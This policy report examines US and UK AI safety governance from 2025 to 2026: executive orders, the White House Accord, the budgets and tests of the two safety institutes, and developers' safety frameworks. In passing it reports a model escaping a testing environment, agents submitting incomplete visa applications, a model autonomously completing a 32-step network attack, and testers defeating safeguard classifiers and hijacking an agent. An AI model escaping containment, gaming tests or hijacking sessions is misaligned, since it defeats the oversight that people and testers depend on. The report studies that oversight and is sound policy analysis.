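2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the protection of classified systems, decides after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
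3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework and would arguably meet it in full. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public release may come later. Section 3 contains nothing about what should happen if the government finds something alarming during that period. It states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

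Biden's order used a public threshold of 10^26 operations, which a developer could check with arithmetic, but computing power is a crude guide to danger. The new trigger measures a dangerous ability directly, and officials can update it as models change, which keeps it from becoming outdated as fixed thresholds do. But nobody outside a small group can tell where the new threshold is or whether officials have moved it for good reasons. It also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen does not count on that ground, though Biden's definition could include it.

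The agencies in charge also changed. Under Biden, the Commerce Department collected the reports and NIST wrote the testing guidance. Trump gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and told them to consult the White House and, through NIST, the Commerce Department.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that the process could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also says that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could create a security problem, since attackers might look for them there. Funding is uncertain too, because the order relies on existing appropriations and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

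However, participation may be less voluntary than the order's text implies. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Other developers that saw this have a reason to accept the government's invitation. If this influences them, some of the order's practical force comes from powers it does not mention, and it is hard to predict how a later administration would use those powers.

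In October, Mingyan Liu criticized the order in more detail in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check by people who have the expertise to catch its errors. She also points out that the order contains no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners, even though trusted partners get early access to some of the most capable systems in the world. Liu proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

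The second proposal seems easy to accept, since criteria for partners need not reveal anything about the benchmark. The first would solve only part of the problem. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities and suitable staff. But Liu wants the Department of Defense to designate them, many of their contracts come from that department, and the NSA belongs to it, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the agency whose judgment they were supposed to check. There is also a real argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because a developer that knew the test items could train a model to pass or fail. Letting assessors from outside the defense establishment see the classified material would address both concerns, if enough of them could get security clearances.

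A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). As of 4 August, the White House had not released the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). That day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies attended a White House meeting about the framework. Smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), with some reason, because a company cannot plan a release around a framework it hasn't seen. CBS News reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

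### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The next federal text left most of the checking to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised controls to monitor its models in training and in use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep them from hacking or entering other systems unintentionally. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again. Both report to an independent committee of the board.

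Crowell & Moring compare the Accord with the voluntary commitments that Biden got from AI companies in July and September 2023. The two are close in legal form but differ in content. In 2023 companies promised to have outsiders test their models before release and to publish reports on what the models could do. The Accord's auditor examines whether a company's controls and monitoring work properly. This is arguably better for catching problems during training, when a model may already have access to tools and networks, but it is less useful for finding out whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

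The auditors also lack a common standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards themselves. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs had already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, and these meetings could lead to more. The Accord says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time".

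Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the defence department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. At its first official meeting on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends on 12 February 2027.

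No one raised new laws or rules at the meeting, but the members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It would cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These resemble the three examples in Biden's definition, which were cyberattacks, weapons, and models that evade human control. The June order had left out the third subject. Its return, together with the Accord's promise to keep models out of systems they should not enter, is evidence against the strong form of the conversion reading, in which loss of control would drop off the government's list. The evidence is fairly weak, because commissioning a report on a subject is a much smaller commitment than requiring companies to test for it.

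The Force may also restore a reporting duty. Michael is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton told an interviewer on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). He cited a recent case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during tests. He said, "If your product does that, you are responsible," and rejected the idea that a system's autonomy might excuse its developer.

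Mandatory incident reports would be the first federal reporting duty for frontier developers since January 2025, although Clayton did not say which legal power would support them. Developers would file them only after an incident, later in a model's life than the reports Biden wanted, which were due whether or not anything had gone wrong.

### Which duties came back

The table matches the main parts of Biden's order with the closest provision in the federal texts of 2025 and 2026.

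| Biden's order, 2023 | Closest later provision | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report large training runs | A developer may ask whether its model is "covered" | Voluntary, and only for hacking ability |
| Developers hand over safety test results | The government may examine a covered model for up to 30 days | Direct access to the model, but voluntary and with a secret threshold |
| Developers report how they protect model weights | Security agencies work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI | Assistance in place of a reporting duty |
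| Owners of large computing clusters report them | None | Not restored |
| Cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | None | Not restored |
| NIST writes guidance on red teaming | NIST and CAISI write evaluation guidelines for federal agencies, and the Accord's signatories agree on their own standards | Divided between government and industry |
| Agencies assess AI risks to critical infrastructure | Clearinghouse for software flaws, cyber defence orders, the Force's risk report | Largely restored, with more emphasis on repairs |
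| Agencies act against discrimination by AI systems | None. The Action Plan removes diversity from NIST's framework | Reversed |

The third row is based on a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service describes alongside the order. Trump issued it mainly to give national security staff the most advanced models, but it also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable, steerable and controllable. The government has therefore kept a safety standard for the AI it uses itself.

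The 2026 process is stronger in one respect than what it replaced, because the June order allows government testers to examine the model themselves. Biden's order left officials to rely on the company's own account of its tests. CAISI's agreements with developers had already provided for access, but no earlier presidential order had done so.

The government never regained its ability to see frontier development as a whole. With a list of training runs and large computing clusters, officials would have known who was building what, including developers that preferred to stay unnoticed. The voluntary process of 2026 covers only companies that come forward. The difference may be small for a well-known company with a reputation to protect. It matters more for a newcomer that has a great deal of computing power and does not want to talk to the NSA, because the June order gives officials no way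 to find such a company.

### The first deadlines

Most of these texts can remain true for years without anyone acting on them. A benchmark can exist without any developer submitting a model to it, and the secrecy around the August framework would keep outsiders from knowing whether one had. The Accord became somewhat easier to check on 3 December 2026, when administration officials and the six signatories met and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

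By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls that monitor its models' alignment. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording is looser for the independent board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by the same date.

A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards for the auditor to work from, which is a little odd. This order may be sensible if the auditors help write the standards, but it could also leave them checking a company against whatever it has chosen to promise. It will be easy to confirm that a company has hired an auditor, since the company has good reason to announce it. The findings will be harder to obtain because, under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's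 own board.

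## What the testing institutes' money, staff and tests show

The auditors whom companies hire under the Accord have no earlier work to build on, but the British and American testing institutes have examined frontier models since 2024. Their budgets, staff and test results therefore show better than any order or declaration whether the work continued after the politics changed. The two institutes are also suited to comparison because they began in the same month with similar aims.

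The American body took a third name in the autumn of 2026, after Trump's order on terminology. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although CAISI is still more familiar. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the order defines super intelligence as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the new wording did not by itself change what the center tests.

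| | UK AISI, 2024 | UK AISI, latest | CAISI, 2024 | CAISI, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Misuse, societal impacts, loss of control | Serious risks with security implications; bias and free speech excluded | National security, public safety, individual rights | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models |
| Budget | Share of a £100 million starting sum | £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
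| Technical staff | Over 30 (May) | Over 100 | Unclear | Unclear, after departures |
| Leadership | One director | Two directors | One director | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Ministerial decision | Departmental decision | Departmental decision |
| Access agreements | Voluntary access from leading developers | Includes Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
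| Tests | Five models in its first published results | More than 30 models by December 2025 | Two joint reports with the UK | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

In the last row, the British figure is the number of models tested and the American figure is the number of evaluations. A single model can go through several evaluations, so the row does not show which institute did more.

### Steady money for a narrower British remit

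Peter Kyle narrowed the British institute's remit when he renamed it in February 2025. The government said the institute would work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's 2023 founding paper had listed societal impacts among the things to evaluate, along with misuse and loss of control.

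The institute's work on bias is the clearest loss, but some of its other societal work continued. Late in 2025 the institute reported that nearly one in ten people in Britain used chatbots or similar systems for emotional purposes every week. It also worked on a study, published in *Science*, that trained language models to be politically persuasive. The training made them up to 51% more persuasive and systematically less accurate. Neither project is about weapons or hacking, although an official could describe political persuasion as a security matter.

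A few months after the institute was renamed, ministers gave it £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. In October, DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that then housed the institute, gave yearly figures of £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". The £66 million is a better baseline than the £100 million of 2023, which was a starting sum and not a yearly budget. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26, or about 19% less at 3% inflation. Both declines are just within the margin of a fifth that counts as lasting.

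The funding is steady, but it doesn't suggest enthusiasm. Of the nine organizations and programmes in DSIT's plan, only the institute and the British contribution to EU programmes get less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. DSIT also kept the right to move money away from work that wasn't producing results. But ministers made this commitment midway through the 2025 retreat, a year before the incidents that brought AI safety back into the news. A later revival therefore cannot explain the commitment, which is also the opposite of what we would expect if AI safety institutions had collapsed in 2025.

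Revival better describes what came next. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period for the money. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents. This is layering in Streeck and Thelen's sense, because the government kept the old institute and put a new body beside it. The new body may end up with the more urgent work.

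The institute has also survived two changes of prime minister. A Conservative government founded it, and Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it. When Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, he abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The institute's leadership also changed several times. Early in 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the *AI Security Institute* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. By November it had two directors. Moving the institute didn't require an act of Parliament because it was a directorate of a ministry and had no legal existence of its own, so a less interested prime minister could just as easily move it away from the centre of government.

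The AI Security Institute has the prime minister's attention for now. On 29 November its directors wrote to him about AI systems that build their successors without human involvement. The government published the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they considered this prospect much closer than it had been a few months earlier. They also thought current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would work on much more capable systems. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards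 before the next G20 meeting, and other countries may use its expertise.

A body that had switched entirely to hacking and weapons probably wouldn't have written that letter. In Britain, loss of control is still on the list and outsiders can still read the results, so the claim that such a switch took place is right only about the exclusion of bias.

### More access and fewer published results at CAISI

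CAISI had a worse 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February. News reports that month said NIST was preparing to dismiss several hundred recently hired employees, and much of the young institute's staff had been hired recently. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. He also wanted it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its priorities no longer included individual rights, which had been part of its 2024 strategy.

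It then lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took the post and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. He was still acting head in November, according to the Associated Press (AP) in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

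CAISI's access to models grew during the same months. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from August 2024. CAISI had renegotiated those two to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain which clauses had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the new terms helped or hurt the testers.

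All five agreements let the government examine models before and after release. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The institute set up TRAINS in November 2024, under the Biden administration, so the security work that looks like conversion in 2026 was partly inherited.

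Soon after signing, the administration made this work harder to see. In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, Transformer reports. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until agencies had carried out Executive Order 14409, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). The Standing reports that CAISI had by then published more than 40 evaluations, but NIST claimed only to have *completed* that many. Much of the work was already out of public view before June.

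The center gained some defenders after it stopped publishing. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication resume, according to Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). His request, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), argued that AI companies trusted NIST's experts and that the public evaluations had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones. In August a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked how the administration assessed frontier models and limited access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna complained about the lack of a director and the end of findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, in House Select Committee on the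 CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). OpenAI, which CAISI tests, had also asked for more money for the center.

Outsiders from both parties and from industry valued the center enough to object when it went quiet, which Selznick would have recognized as a mark of an institution. But they valued different things about it. Budd and Khanna both stressed China, and a center that published only on Chinese models would satisfy much of their complaint but tell the public nothing about American ones.

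Control has moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that three senior officials would transfer there and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. AP's sources described an informal reporting line and said that critics fear officials will soften or bury findings to please the industry, while others expect the center to gain standing and perhaps money from being closer to the president. Whether results are published seems to matter more than how close a testing body is to power. Britain moved its institute to the prime minister's office in July, and the directors' warning there appeared in full within a day.

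CAISI's unchanged budget passes the money indicator but may still be too small for the job. AP estimates that it is about an eighth of the British budget. That ratio roughly fits a British budget of £60 million, so it probably leaves out the Chancellor's extra £120 million. Meanwhile, CAISI's work has grown, with five developers to test instead of two. NIST also lists an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy, a research partnership with the nonprofit OpenMined, and an April 2026 assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

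NIST has kept a more open kind of testing going elsewhere. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, on its AI Technology Evaluation, which uses data that developers cannot get in advance. NIST keeps the test questions in a closed testbed because a model that has trained on them may remember the answers, which would make its score a poor measure of its ability. The first round covers image analysis in three fields, starting with quantum science, according to Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*. This is useful measurement research of the kind NIST has done for decades, but it cannot replace published tests of whether a model can break into a network.

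Of the eight indicators, CAISI does well on access and adequately on money, but badly on leadership and on the publication half of continuity. It may be testing more models than ever, so "hollowed out" is too strong. "Conversion" describes CAISI better than it describes UK AISI, because CAISI now works on a narrower range of subjects and less of its work is public.

### From access to report

A pre-deployment test follows roughly the same course in both countries.

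1. The developer and the institute agree on what the testers may see, how they will protect it, and what they may publish.
2. Some days or weeks before release, the developer opens a nearly finished model to them, usually over a secure connection, so that the weights stay on its own servers. NIST says developers frequently supply a version with reduced or no safeguards. A model that refuses every question about pathogens reveals little about what it knows.
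3. The testers put questions to the model and set it longer tasks in an isolated computer environment, where it can write and run code. Specialists separately try to break the safeguards on the version meant for the public.
4. They repeat the tasks, because a model may fail once and succeed the next time, and compare the scores with those of earlier models or human experts.
5. They give the developer their findings. The developer decides what to fix and when to release, and one side or both may publish a summary.

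Step 4 has become harder as models have turned into agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told AP that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't read the whole record of an agent's actions can miss a serious mistake it made before reaching the correct result. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for this, even in simple cases.

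The British institute set a long task for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The model had to carry out a 32-step attack without human help on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The attack began with finding out what was on the network and ended with control of it. In April 2026 the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute said no earlier model had finished it at all. In May a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, finished it in 6 of 10.

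The rise from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence of improvement, because each version had only ten attempts. If both versions had the same success rate of about 45%, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The step from no completions by any model to several is much firmer evidence that something had changed. The scores don't directly measure the danger to a real company, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It is reasonable to conclude that the model could take over a poorly defended network some of the time, but any stronger conclusion would require the same test with defenders.

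The result also shows that government money can buy a score independent of the developer. Anthropic could have run a similar range itself, but the public would then have had only the company's word for the score.

### A network that works on methods

The international network of institutes has also survived, although it has produced less. The name it adopted in December 2025 replaces "safety" with "measurement" and "evaluation", and describes its work quite well. By then its members had run three joint exercises, all mainly about how to test.

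In the first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared the results. They found that small differences in setup could change the scores. In the second, led by Singapore and Japan, members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and humans needed to check the automated graders. In the third, in mid-2025, members tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

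These exercises used models that were already public, so they could improve later tests but could not have kept a dangerous model off the market. The language results are probably the most useful, since a developer in California has little reason to check its safeguards in Telugu unless someone else does it first. The network has lasted in a modest form, but it has never had much influence on releases.

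Its members are set up very differently. Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, is part of a government agency for information technology and mostly writes guidance on evaluation and red teaming. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada promised its institute, which shares the abbreviation CAISI, 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and researchers outside government do much of the work. Korea placed its institute in a state research laboratory and, unlike Britain and the United States, provided for it in legislation, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

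Unlike the network's other members, the EU AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, and in serious cases restrict the model or order it off the European market. The act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. The office comes closest to having the enforcement powers that critics say the other members lack, though having them doesn't mean it will use them well.

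### Whether testing protects anyone without a power to block

Critics of voluntary testing argue that a developer that dislikes a finding can release the model anyway, so the test changes nothing when it matters most. Transformer makes this argument about the United States, where it says vetting has little influence on real outcomes. The objection applies equally to Britain, whose ministers ruled out any role for the institute in release decisions when they founded it.

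The first published joint test gives it some support. In 2024 the two institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and found that they could routinely get around its built-in safeguards. The model came out on schedule, and the institutes published their report about four weeks later. But other models of the time had the same weakness, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much less capable than the models of 2026.

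A more recent case is more worrying. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) quotes the institutes' evaluations, which found that a model could still attempt exploit development and offensive cyber operations during testing. He writes that the same model escaped a testing environment in August. Khanna wanted to embarrass the administration, and his letter doesn't establish that a different response to the finding would have prevented the escape. But the government had a relevant warning, and its testers had no authority to make anyone act on it.

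OpenAI also described two cases in which the institutes' findings led to changes, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025). CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day after CAISI reported them. UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to technical fixes and others to better training for the filters that watch for dangerous requests.

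Anthropic published a similar account the same month, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institutes had tested the classifiers that block requests for help with weapons, and found methods that defeated them across many questions. One was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of blocking only that method. The Economist reported in February 2026 that UK AISI had found several serious weaknesses in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and that the developer fixed them before launch.

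These cases show that voluntary testing has some effect. They come from at least two developers and concern safeguards against severe harm. But two of the accounts were written by the companies that made the fixes, and a company has little reason to publicize findings it ignored. The repairs were also fairly easy. A developer has its own reasons to fix a flaw that lets strangers hijack its product, especially when the fix takes a day's engineering. No finding in these accounts led a developer to postpone a release by months or abandon a model, and those are the decisions where a power to block releases would matter.

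Testers also shouldn't get credit for every delay. On 30 November 2026, the day Burnham published the institute's warning, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports both events without connecting them. Burnham had spoken to the chief executive two days earlier, which may have influenced the decision, but a test result that prompted the delay would be much better evidence that testers deserve credit.

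Defenders of the current arrangement have a better argument than the bug fixes, which is that developers share more with an institute that cannot block a release. Developers would treat an institute with that power as a regulator. They now hand over models without safeguards, and OpenAI let British testers see the internal reasoning of its safety monitors. A company's lawyers might advise against that if every finding could stop a product. NIST relies on this logic when it says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". The argument has some force for flaws that the developer wants to fix. It is weak when a model is dangerous because of what it can do, since the developer would then have to delay release and its competitors won't.

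Testers can also have influence by informing people who have the power to act. The American government had already required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, although CAISI itself had no power to block models. Burnham set up a cabinet committee after hearing from his institute. This kind of influence depends on officials reading the findings and being willing to act, and it works better when Parliament, Congress and the press can read them too. CAISI's silence since June is therefore a bigger problem than its lack of a veto. Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn told AP that if companies run their own evaluations and also hire outside firms, it is no longer clear what government testing is for. One answer is that a company can limit an outside firm's access or dismiss it, but cannot dismiss CAISI. The company can still stop sending models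 to either institute, though, and without a statute neither could do much about it.

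## What developers' safety frameworks promise and whether they held

A testing institute can warn a developer about a model, but the developer decides how to respond. A safety framework is meant to settle that response in advance, before a finished model and a launch date make caution harder. When companies agreed at Seoul to publish these frameworks, the dangers they described were mostly beyond any model's abilities. By 2026 some models had reached those abilities, and developers had to decide whether to follow their frameworks.

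### From a dangerous capability to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed and fairly typical example. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each kind of danger, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

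Next, testers evaluate a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. They start with automated tests, and OpenAI chooses in advance which scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, experts can follow up with slower work such as laboratory studies. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of it.

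Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that level until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends what to do. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks they are warranted, so the process can run without anyone from outside the company.

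### Twelve frameworks, some without thresholds

Three companies had published detailed frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024) compares them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed such policies in 2023. The December 2025 edition (METR, 2025) covers twelve companies. At Seoul, companies had accepted a 2025 deadline for publishing frameworks, and the number that had done so more than doubled that year, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025).

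Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so eight had missed the deadline by most of a year. Six of the eight, including France's Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on devices. None of the eight faced a penalty, because the commitments did not include any.

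METR looked for nine elements that the first three frameworks had in common. It found these in the twelve frameworks of December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updates | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
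| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing for a model's full capability | 7 |

Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, so their documents hardly count as safety frameworks in the sense of the Seoul commitments. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are real harms but not the kind those commitments address. Trying to draw out everything a model can do was the least common element of the frameworks and may also be the most important, because a company that does not try may honestly report that its model is below a threshold when the model is well above it.

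METR's count rose between 2024 and 2025, while political support for the 2023 consensus was falling. This is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. But METR counted what companies wrote, and even vague statements received full credit.

### What successive versions changed

| Framework | Added | Loosened | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 to February 2026 | Safety roadmap, risk reports, external review of those reports | A pause now depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors | The unconditional pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
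| OpenAI, 2023 to April 2025 | AI self-improvement as a separate category, reports on safeguards | Safeguards may be reduced if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Persuasion, and the "low" and "medium" risk levels |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 to September 2025 | Harmful manipulation, misalignment | No clear case | No clear case |

The most important change was to Anthropic's policy. The company's first version, in 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not have the next level's safeguards ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate measures. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February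 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will build the most capable models, and the careful developer will have less influence over laws and industry practice. On this view, the old pledge would have greatly weakened Anthropic's position without making anyone safer. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. In a close race, every leading developer can honestly say it has none, so a pledge that depends on having one may never apply to anyone. The old pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on what other companies did.

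When Anthropic gave up the pledge, it replaced a promise about what it would do with promises about what it would disclose. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports and for what those reviewers may see. Under this arrangement, METR reviewed the part of the February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders can check promises about disclosure more easily, but a company can keep them all and still train a dangerous model.

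Anthropic has also been revising its policy more often. It published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and five between February and July 2026, according to the change log in the July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Frequent revision is reasonable when models change this fast, but it makes the policy less useful as a commitment, because a developer that can change a rule in a few weeks gives up little by announcing it.

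OpenAI loosened its framework earlier and drew somewhat more criticism for it than the text justifies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and that it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The old "medium risk" limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the new rule, that a High model needs safeguards which sufficiently minimize the risk, is closer to it than the wording suggests. The new rule is vaguer, though, because the old one required a score.

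OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions should prevent a secret race to the bottom, but not a slow public one in which each company keeps its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful competitor.

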